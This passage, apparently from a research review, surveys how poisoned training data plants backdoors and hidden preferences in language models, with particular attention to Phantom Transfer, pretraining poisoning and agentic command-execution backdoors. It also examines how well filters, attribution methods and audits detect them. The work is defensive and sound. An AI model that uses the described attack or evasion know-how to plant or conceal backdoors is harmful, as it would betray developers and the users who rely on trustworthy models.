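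They first tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Searching the training data for similar text doesn't help, because the harmful answers have nothing to do with code. They scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well their gradients aligned with those of the harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example outranked a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50%.

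Even the better result would be too weak to pick out a small number of poisoned examples in a large dataset. If poisoned examples in a dataset the size of Tulu 3 ranked above 86.5% of the clean ones on average, about 127,000 clean examples would still rank above a typical poisoned one. A backdoor with a fixed trigger might stand out much more, but Reddy and colleagues did not test one.

In the second experiment, they carried out the whole procedure, including retraining. They scored the examples in Tulu 3 against 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the highest-scoring 20%, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. They then attacked the models with harmful requests followed by text optimised to get past the model's refusals. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

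| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by an AI judge | 20% removed by gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

On all four models, the gradient filter beat the AI judge, which read each example and rated its safety. Filtering mostly preserved scores on general ability tests. The gradients came from a model with only 0.6 billion weights that was not one of the four, so a defender may be able to score data with a small model and use the scores to filter data for a larger one.

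But deleting nearly 188,000 examples left most of the weakness in place. As far as anyone knows, nobody had poisoned Tulu 3, and many of the deleted examples looked harmless, such as simple arithmetic stories and failed attempts to run Python code. Reddy and colleagues treat these patterns as only suggestive.

### When deleting the top examples changes little

Luo and colleagues tested the formula's prediction. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four models by influence on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They then took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and retrained with those examples either deleted or counted twice. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught abstention should have reduced it, and deleting those that supposedly discouraged it should have increased it. Instead, the effects were unstable, no more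 reliable than those of changing random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

They found the same with safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. The ordinary model scored 0.792 on a test of refusing disguised harmful requests. The score was 0.784 whether they deleted the examples that supposedly helped most or those that supposedly hurt most.

The ranking still identified examples that could shift the behaviour, even though deleting them did very little. When Luo and colleagues kept the questions in the supposedly helpful group but rewrote the answers as refusals, the score rose to 0.880, compared with 0.795 when they rewrote random examples.

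Rosser and Lee report a similar result for OLMo 3 in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a model on 25,000 examples from its public data and tried to remove habits such as using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, then retrained. This generally worked no better than deleting random examples, whichever method they used. Refusal was the main exception. Many of the habits also appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. Their best guess is that the model had picked up these habits in earlier training and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out.

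A planted backdoor should be easier to remove than a habit of this kind. Only the 50 pairs in the cooking data link copper kettles to turnips, so a model trained without them can't learn the link. This would not hold if an attacker had spread the signal across much of the dataset. Rosser and Lee ran a control experiment closer to this case. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, and the resulting model gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time. For each method, they then deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained.

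The harmful rate fell to 13.9% with random deletion and to 12.2% with EK-FAC. It fell to 2.7% with a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and to zero with an AI judge that read the examples. EK-FAC, the method closest to the influence formula, therefore barely beat random deletion, even though the other results show that deletion could work. The judge had an advantage because risky financial advice is easy to recognise in the text.

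In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary influence functions often pick out training examples because they share incidental words with the test prompt, such as legal or tax terms, which may partly explain why these functions do poorly. Their alternative method measures influence on a concept inside the model rather than on one particular output. Simple classifiers on activations approximate this method well and run more than ten times faster.

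### Tracing a fault through OLMo's public data

The OLMo models allow a fuller test because their developer, the non-profit institute Ai2, publishes each model's training data, recipes and intermediate versions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigates a fault that nobody planted. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After the next stage, training on preference data, it complied with many of them if they also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused without that instruction, so the instruction worked much like a trigger.

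Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, compared a model before and after preference training. For 150 prompts where the earlier version refused and the later one complied, the researchers subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences into one direction. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they also subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how well the result matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request that the rejected answer refused.

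They then repeated the preference training with different corrections and measured harmful answers on 120 separate prompts:

- Deleting the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%.
- Swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on those pairs reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics.
- Twenty AI models had written the answers in the dataset. Leaving out the four that contributed most to the fault reduced harmful answers by 84%.

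Ranking the dataset with Goodfire's method cost about \$30 in computing, compared with \$320 for a version of LESS and \$500 for an AI judge. With 30,000 pairs deleted, Goodfire's method also reduced the fault more than the other two methods did, but both of them did better at the smallest number of deletions.

Someone with only the final weights could have noticed this fault, but could not have made any of the three corrections. The researchers needed the preference pairs to find the cause, the earlier version of the model to compare and retrain, and the record of which AI wrote each answer to find the four bad sources. Ai2 (2026) makes the same argument about a later Goodfire study of Olmo 3. The study's lead researchers say the public data let them test each part of the pipeline instead of guessing. Ai2 has an interest in promoting openness, but the retraining results support its argument.

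Public training data can also help check a finding made from the weights alone. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that three of the directions in which fine-tuning had changed an OLMo model seemed to concern Midjourney, an image generator. Samples of 3,000 examples each from the model's public fine-tuning and preference data contained only three and four examples of Midjourney material (0.10% and 0.13%), but these confirm that the topic was in the data.

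### When nobody has seen the triggered behaviour

An influence score measures how much a training example affected a particular output, so a defender who has never seen the triggered behaviour has no bad output to trace. If nobody at the cooking company has asked about a copper kettle, every answer it has seen is normal, and tracing those answers leads to normal training pairs. Even with public data, the defender still has to find the trigger by other means, wait for a victim to report it, or use a method that works without an observed example of the bad behaviour.

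*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) removes the need to know which output is bad, although the attacker's target must still be among the inputs the defender examines. The method looks for inputs whose output depends unusually heavily on a small group of training examples, as a poisoned output should. It also corrects a bias in ordinary influence scores. When a model has learned an example thoroughly, its loss on that example is almost zero and the gradient is tiny, so the example gets a low score even if it produced the behaviour being traced.

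Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a tool that runs preference data through a model before training on it and predicts which behaviours the training will strengthen. In Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3, the tool found behaviours that few people would think to test for, including a new enthusiasm for fan fiction about dead fish. It also found a planted fault that made models mention goblins in about half their answers, and the researchers removed it. But the goblins appeared in all sorts of conversations, so ordinary testing would have caught them too. A backdoor with a rare trigger would be a harder test. Goodfire, which sells the tool, reports that it could only partly correct some other faults, such as invented web links.

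Some filters use gradients without any target output. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the model's last layer, which turns activations into word predictions. They then measure how widely that gradient spreads over different directions. If $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$ are the gradient's 16 largest singular values, which give its strength in each direction, the score is

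$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

A gradient concentrated in one direction scores 0, a gradient split evenly between four directions scores 0.5, and a gradient spread evenly over all 16 scores 1. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and target behaviour from them. The filter looks for a gap between low and high scores and deletes the examples above it. If there is no clear gap, it uses a fixed cut-off of 0.7.

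The researchers tested GradSentry on Llama 2 7B, using four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples and four kinds of trigger, one of them a writing style. With 10% of the data poisoned, it caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate after retraining was zero. It also caught all the poison at every rate tested from 1% to 90%, and an attack the researchers designed to evade it failed. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so the cooking company could screen its 10,000 pairs in three to eight minutes.

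False alarms varied by dataset. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean. When the datasets contained no poison, the filter flagged 10.6% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the others.

All of these attacks made the model add a fixed sentence with a link to the end of its answer. This may have made the poison easier to detect because it made the answers longer. The last layer's gradient is a sum of one term per answer token, and each term points in a single direction. A one-token answer therefore always scores 0, while adding a sentence to a short answer gives its gradient more directions to spread over. If the filter is partly measuring answer length, it would raise many more false alarms on general instruction data, where clean answers often run to several paragraphs.

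Reddy and colleagues point out that GradSentry and similar filters also don't cover emergent misalignment. These filters look for backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response, but emergent misalignment involves neither, and the harmful behaviour appears on subjects that the training data never mentions.

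## Phantom Transfer: eleven data-level defences tested on one kind of poison

Draganov and colleagues tested data-side defences on another kind of poison that needs neither a trigger nor a fixed response. In their attack, Phantom Transfer, a model with a hidden preference, such as a love of Catholicism, writes short, ordinary answers to everyday requests. Other models trained on those answers acquire the preference, although the answers don't mention it.

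The attack builds on *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), in which a "teacher" model that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way. But Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Phantom Transfer doesn't have this limit. Training on answers written by Google's Gemma-3 also changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, as well as OLMo 2.

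Draganov and colleagues used four main targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. They asked each trained model roughly 50 questions, such as which religion it liked best, and counted the answers that named the target. Over 32 training runs, the average attack success rate was 51%, compared with 0.25% after training on clean answers. The preference appears without any trigger, so this version of the attack is not a backdoor.

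### What each defender knew

The eleven defences apparently include a control that deletes a random 10% of the examples. Several of the others come in a basic version and an "oracle" version, which uses information a real defender would lack.

The **word-frequency filter** compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a clean reference dataset, then deletes every example that contains a word far more common in the suspect data. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the filter would delete at most 5% of a clean dataset. In the oracle version, the reference is the clean counterpart of the poisoned dataset, so the poison is the only difference between the two.

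**Language-model judges.** A judge is a language model that reads each example and decides whether to delete it. In the basic version, GPT-5.1-mini first reads up to 1,000 random examples and describes any suspected poison, then checks every example against that description. Its prompt says that the dataset is meant to teach short answers and might be poisoned. The oracle judge instead gets a full account of the attack and its target. When the target is Catholicism, the oracle judge is told to flag even indirect associations, such as stained glass or Latin phrases.

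**Paraphrasing** uses GPT-5.1-mini to reword every answer, so "Fireworks are exploding" becomes "Fireworks are going off". It deletes no answers and requires no knowledge of the target. It should work if the poison depends on exact wording.

The researchers ran four representation-based detectors: spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and isolation forest. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random points and treats examples that end up alone after only a few splits as outliers.

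One defence was a classifier, a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 trained on 12,000 clean and 12,000 poisoned examples for each of the four targets. A real defender would not have labelled examples of the poison they were looking for.

### The same filters on other poison

The word filter and the judges did well on attacks from earlier research. On a dataset with the trigger word "BadMagick", the basic word filter and the basic judge both caught every poisoned example, with false positive rates of 0% and 6% respectively. On a dataset that gives models Hitler's persona, the oracle versions of both also caught every poisoned example. On another about Israeli dishes, the oracle judge caught them all, but the oracle word filter caught none.

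Phantom Transfer also rebuilt two attacks in which harmless answers, such as the name of a flower, stand for something else. An oracle judge caught all 2,070 poisoned examples and flagged none of the 2,070 clean ones. This judge was GPT-5, not the smaller model used elsewhere, and its instructions explained what the answers stood for, so it only had to recognise a known pattern.

On Phantom Transfer, the word filter caught 4.1% to 5.4% of poisoned examples, the basic judge 0.1% to 1.2%, and the oracle judge 1.4% to 5.8%. The basic word filter also flagged 3.6% of clean examples and the basic judge 7.8%, so neither could usefully tell poisoned examples from clean ones. The word filter mostly reacted to code formatting. The oracle judge flagged answers with a faint link to the target, such as "choir" as a rhyme for "fire" and "spire".

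The researchers trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the data that remained after each defence. Gemma-3 had written the answers in that data. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4.1 Mini's test answers that named the target.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 76 | 65 | 46 |
| Random 10% deleted | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, basic | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 |
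| Word frequency, oracle | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Judge, basic | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Judge, oracle | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrasing | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
| SPECTRE | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so two figures can differ by nearly 20 points by chance, before counting differences between training runs. Most of the defences are therefore hard to distinguish from random deletion.

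Paraphrasing is an exception. Across all four student models and all four targets, the average success rate was 35.9% after paraphrasing, compared with 55.7% after random deletion and 47.7% after the oracle judge. Paraphrasing therefore removed about a third of the effect, although Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal. Models trained on the paraphrased data were still far more biased than models trained on clean data.

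A defender who paraphrases the training data also has to trust the model that does the paraphrasing. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a model with a strong preference for a particular animal to paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student model on the faithful paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The student acquired the preference even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

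The classifier's success against the Stalin data may not be real. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found that one of the released Stalin files, labelled as Gemma-3's, seems to be a copy of the file written by GPT-4.1. With the GPT-4.1 file, the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini was 0% even without a defence. If the classifier was tested on the copied file, the zero in the table is not evidence that the classifier worked.

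### Why deleting examples could not help much

In most of these datasets, the biased model had written every answer, so every example was poisoned. Outlier detectors look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest. With no clean majority to compare against, they could only pick out examples that were unusual for some other reason.

Even a much better filter would have had difficulty stopping the poisoning, because the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post by the same researchers, reports that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. If a filter deleted 90% of a wholly poisoned dataset, the remaining 10% would still be wholly poisoned. To stop the attack by deletion alone, a filter would have to remove nearly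 everything, and it would then be more sensible to reject the dataset.

Adding clean data is more promising. It weakened the attack, and the post reports that one half-clean dataset had no poisoning effect. A reader of the post suggested that ordinary examples counteract a general preference, but not a backdoor whose trigger they never contain. For instance, adding questions about bread to the cooking assistant's data would not weaken the link between copper kettles and turnips. Dilution also requires a lot of clean data that the defender can trust.

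The detectors also took their representations from a separate sentence encoder, not from the model trained on the poison, so they missed any separation that training produced. A fairer test would use a mostly clean dataset and the activations of a model trained on it. In a backdoor version of the attack, half the data is clean and the model learns to favour Catholicism when Reagan is mentioned. The backdoor survived the oracle judge and paraphrasing, but the researchers report no results for the outlier detectors on that dataset.

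The study also leaves open how widely the attack works. When the researchers tried 30 public figures as targets on the largest Gemma-3 model, the success rate rose by at least 20 points for eight of them and by no more than 4 points for half. They trained the open-weight models through adapters, without changing all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the original owl effect depends on this kind of training, so full fine-tuning might give different results here too. The researchers did not formally test human reviewers, who might notice patterns that the judges missed, but they write in their post that they can't point to the poison even when they know the target.

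### Evidence spread across a whole dataset

The classifier trained on real poison assigned 40% of held-out examples to the correct class out of five, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Single examples therefore carry some information, but too little for reliable filtering.

Weak evidence can add up, though. Suppose 50% of clean answers have a slightly formal tone, compared with 52% of poisoned ones. One formal answer is almost no evidence of poisoning. But 10,000 clean answers should contain about 5,000 formal ones, give or take 50, so finding 5,200 would be strong evidence that the dataset differs from a clean one.

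Jürß and Liò applied this idea to the Phantom Transfer data. They took each question $q$ and answer $a$ in a dataset $D$, obtained a clean model's answer $a'_q$ to the same question, and averaged the difference between the two answers' sentence embeddings:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\big(\phi(a) - \phi(a'_q)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of numbers that a sentence encoder produces. Differences unrelated to the target should mostly cancel out, leaving a direction that reflects the hidden preference. The next step was to find the 20 terms closest to that direction in a vocabulary of 780, which covered countries, religions, politicians, foods and other subjects. For one Catholicism dataset, these included "theology", "Lutheranism" and "Catholicism".

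The test covered 77 datasets with five possible targets. When the clean answers came from an unbiased version of the model that had written the poison, at least one of the 20 terms matched the true target 97% of the time, and terms matched a wrong target 7% of the time. When the defender did not know which model had written the data and used clean answers from two other models, these rates were 57% and 11%. In that case, the clean answers differ from the poisoned ones in style as well as preference, which hides part of the signal. These are the best results from several combinations of encoder, vocabulary and similarity measure, so a defender who had to choose the settings in advance might do worse.

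The method did much better than the filters, but on a different task. Its false positives came from checking poisoned datasets against the wrong targets, not from clean datasets. It always returns 20 terms, just as k-means always returns two groups, so a defender would still have to decide whether the terms indicate poison. It also identifies a subject without showing whether the data favours or opposes it. Every dataset was wholly poisoned. If only 0.5% of the examples carried the same faint signal, the average would shift 1/200 as much.

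A language model can also be asked to guess the target from a sample of the data. Author comments on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post about the attack, describe a test that gave Anthropic's model Claude three poisoned datasets with no explanation of the attack. Claude identified the Stalin dataset as pro-Russian, but described the New York dataset as an attempt to encourage made-up facts and the UK dataset as an attempt to make a model worse at design.

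Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, did include clean datasets in a test of similar poison, which carried social stereotypes. Their method starts from a statement of the suspected bias. They measured how much more probable a model found the dataset's answers after reading that statement, then repeated the measurement with 20 sentences of the same form about neutral subjects, such as volcanoes. The score compares the average increase for the suspected bias, $\bar{w}_{\text{target}}$, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the averages for the 20 neutral sentences:

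$$z = \frac{\bar{w}_{\text{target}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The test flagged a dataset if $z$ was above 3. It flagged 15 of the 24 biased datasets and none of the 12 neutral ones. It flagged all six datasets with a religious stereotype but only one of the six about gender, where the bias also spread less strongly. The defender needs to suspect the right bias and have a suitable scoring model, since a model from a different family produced false alarms.

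*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that removes the need to guess. It requires several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher. The defender fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records how the weights change. The teacher's hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, whereas the skills needed for each task should vary.

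Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 4 along the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so averaging alone would mostly reveal the skill. The variances are about 0.0067 for the trait and 2.67 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, which makes the trait stand out. The full method does the same calculation with a matrix, which also accounts for directions that vary together.

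The defender can then amplify the resulting direction in the model and see what the model talks about. In tests with hidden animal preferences, the models began mentioning the animal in reply to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with little effect on task performance. But the calculation returns a direction even if there is no hidden trait, so it is essential to check what amplifying the direction does. The tests also used a teacher and student with the same base model, as in the owl experiment, so they don't show whether the method would work on Phantom Transfer between different model families.

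### Questioning the trained models

Draganov and colleagues also audited models after training, starting with the simple version of the attack and Reagan as the target. In the direct test, they asked each model four questions, including what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and used GPT-5 to judge whether something seemed off. GPT-5 flagged every evaluation of the four poisoned models, and 30% of those of an unpoisoned Gemma-3.

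These detections were often vague. GPT-5's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Gemma-3, but never for the other two models. The comparison may also overstate the audit's accuracy. If the control was the original Gemma-3 and not a version fine-tuned on clean short answers, GPT-5 could have been reacting partly to the effects of fine-tuning on short answers. Even with clean data, this fine-tuning cut Gemma-3's typical answer from about 500 characters to about 40.

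Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another in conversation, barely separated the poisoned models from the control. With the default instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 on its ten-point scale for behaviour that needs attention, and the control scored 6.4. With instructions to look for favouritism, the poisoned models scored between 4.0 and 6.4, and the control scored 4.5. A third audit supplied the opening words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. GPT-5 found something suspicious in 60% of these evaluations for Gemma-3 and 100% for OLMo 2, compared with 40% for the control. This kind of test can't be run on the closed GPT models.

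A much simpler audit would probably have found the preference. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 Mini for its favourite president, it named Reagan 76% of the time after training on Gemma-3's answers and never after clean training. An auditor who didn't know the target could ask for favourites in a few hundred categories and compare the answers with a clean model's.

Low general ability scores were another possible sign of poisoning. After training on Gemma-3's poisoned answers, GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the data, and a developer couldn't tell from a low score what was wrong.

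The backdoor version was harder to catch because the preference appears mostly when the question mentions Reagan. Direct questioning found something suspicious in 80% of evaluations for Gemma-3, but in only 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo 2, compared with 10% for the control. GPT-5's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for any of the four models.

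## Poison in pretraining data: screening at the largest scale

Most of the Phantom Transfer datasets were small and poisoned throughout. In pretraining data, by contrast, a few hundred poisoned documents may be scattered among billions of clean web pages. Nobody can read a corpus (a body of training text) that large, so a defender needs automatic screening that takes little enough compute to run on all of it.

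### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in the pretraining data matters far more than their share. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data. If the share mattered most, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison.

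The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

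Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. In Phantom Transfer, by contrast, the share of poisoned examples determined the outcome, probably because the poison needed no trigger. Clean data can still affect a backdoor that has a trigger. In a separate test, continued training on clean data slowly weakened one that made a model switch from English to German.

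Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also trained their models on relatively little text, at most about 40 tokens per weight. For comparison, *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-billion-weight model trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, or more than 80 per weight. Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

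### What survives clean post-training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoning survives clean post-training, using models of up to 7 billion weights with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect, making the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt, or favour one product or false claim over another. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist.

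Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous target behaviour, in which an agent writes a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that work through a computer's command line, using clean post-training with instruction examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

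The table gives the results for a trigger that is ordinary text and can occur naturally in a user's request. The researchers drew 32 samples from the model for each test prompt. In the middle column, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of its samples contained the command. The last column gives the share of all samples that contained it. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

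| Model size | Any of 32 samples | Single samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 samples contained the command. A model that wrote the command in only 8% of samples on every prompt would also score about 93% on this any-of-32 measure. Hu and colleagues chose it because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The largest model's single-sample figure is also high, and both measures rise with model size. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model scored only 10.5% on the any-of-32 measure and 1.8% on single samples. On matching prompts without the trigger, the models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of samples, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the backdoor.

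This attack needed far more than 250 documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poison was roughly half a million documents, judging by the counts given for lower rates. In all five runs with 250 documents, no sample contained the command after post-training. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found is therefore specific to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining, and a defender can't assume that every backdoor needs as few documents as theirs or as many as this one.

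Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch nearly all poisoned documents, but they tested no filter, and their results suggest that a weaker one could help a lot. For the largest model and the rare trigger, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced the any-of-32 rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. A filter that caught nine in ten poisoned documents would have had about the same effect. This comparison rests on one training run at each poisoning rate, and the researchers did not repeat it with the more effective trigger.

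### Why one attack grew with size and another shrank

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data poisoned to favour one of two rival companies. At a 0.1% poison rate, the share of comparisons in which a pretrained model preferred that company rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean instruction tuning, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest. With 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, a difference as small as 2.6 points could be noise.

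The two studies differ in several ways:

- **Target behaviour.** Graf and colleagues planted a general preference with no trigger. Hu and colleagues planted a specific action tied to a trigger.
- **Measurement.** Graf and colleagues checked which of two answers the model considered more likely, so a clean model scores about 50%. Hu and colleagues counted how often a command appeared, which a clean model never wrote.
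- **Amount of poison.** Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so their largest model saw about 20 times as much poison as their smallest. This should have made the effect last better in the larger models, so it can't explain the decline.
- **Size and post-training.** The largest model in the propaganda study was smaller than the middle one in the agent study. Its post-training consisted only of instruction tuning on chat and safety data.

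One possible explanation is that post-training removes a behaviour when the clean examples contradict it. Ordinary chat data includes many balanced answers, which could weaken a general preference. Safety training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour that failed to survive in the 2024 study. Clean examples of command-line work would not normally contradict a planted link between some unusual text and one command. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived in models larger than any that Graf and colleagues trained, so this explanation is at best incomplete. Either way, a defender can't rely on post-training to remove whatever the screening missed.

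### A filter for a billion documents

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The filter misses two or three of the poisoned documents and discards about a million clean ones.

This is an excellent result for deletion. The two or three poisoned documents left are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in any of Souly and colleagues' models, and losing a thousandth of the clean text hardly matters. Even a filter that caught only 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would leave just 100. The high true positive rate matters if the attacker has planted more. With 25,000 poisoned documents, the 99% filter would leave 250.

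The same filter is much less useful for finding out whether anyone has poisoned the corpus. Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned, and at 30 seconds each, one person would need about four working years to read them all. Running a second filter with the same error rates on the flagged documents would leave about 245 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones, if the two filters' errors were independent. A few people could read those in a day or two.

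These error rates are much lower than those of the classifiers that developers use to screen web text. Godey and colleagues used 500,000 examples labelled by a larger model to train a classifier that rates documents as low, medium or high quality. On 10,000 test documents, it recognised 63% of the low-quality ones and wrongly rated 2.8% of the others as low. Poison is likely to be harder to detect, since the defender may have no labelled examples of it and doesn't know what the attacker wants.

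### What screening costs

Quality screening at least gives realistic figures for the computing time needed. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), which describes a filtered web dataset, estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a classifier built on a language model takes about 6,000 H100 hours. FastText, a much simpler classifier based on words and short phrases, can score them in 1,000 hours on one machine with 80 ordinary processors. Godey and colleagues used a small neural network, which took about 2,800 GPU hours for 6.5 billion English documents and 800 for a billion French ones.

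The table scales these figures to a billion documents of 820 tokens each, about the average length in the French corpus. Two rows are very rough because they scale up figures for methods that other researchers ran on much smaller post-training datasets.

| Method | Measured by | Cost for a billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| FastText classifier | *Ultra-FineWeb* | 4,400 processor hours |
| Language-model classifier | *Ultra-FineWeb* | 330 H100 hours |
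| Small neural classifier | Godey and colleagues | 430 to 800 GPU hours |
| Gradient scores from a small model | Reddy and colleagues | 8,500 H100 hours |
| AI judge | Goodfire | \$1.3 million |

For comparison, pretraining Hu and colleagues' largest model on 100 billion tokens took 16 H200 chips four and a half days, or about 1,700 GPU hours. Training it on all 820 billion tokens of this imaginary corpus would take about 14,000 GPU hours. The neural classifiers would therefore add only a few per cent to the compute needed to train even a small model. Screening for poison might take more compute than screening for quality, though, because Godey and colleagues' classifier read only the first 512 tokens of each document, which may be enough to judge its quality but not to rule out poison.

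Outlier detectors such as spectral signatures are poorly suited to this scale. The defender has to train one model before filtering and another after, and running every document through the first takes about a third as much computation as training it. The signal would also be tiny. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion and no class labels to narrow the search, Tran and colleagues' condition requires a gap of about 4,900 standard deviations between poisoned and clean text, although a smaller gap might be enough. Influence functions take even more computation, and the defender needs an example of the bad behaviour to trace.

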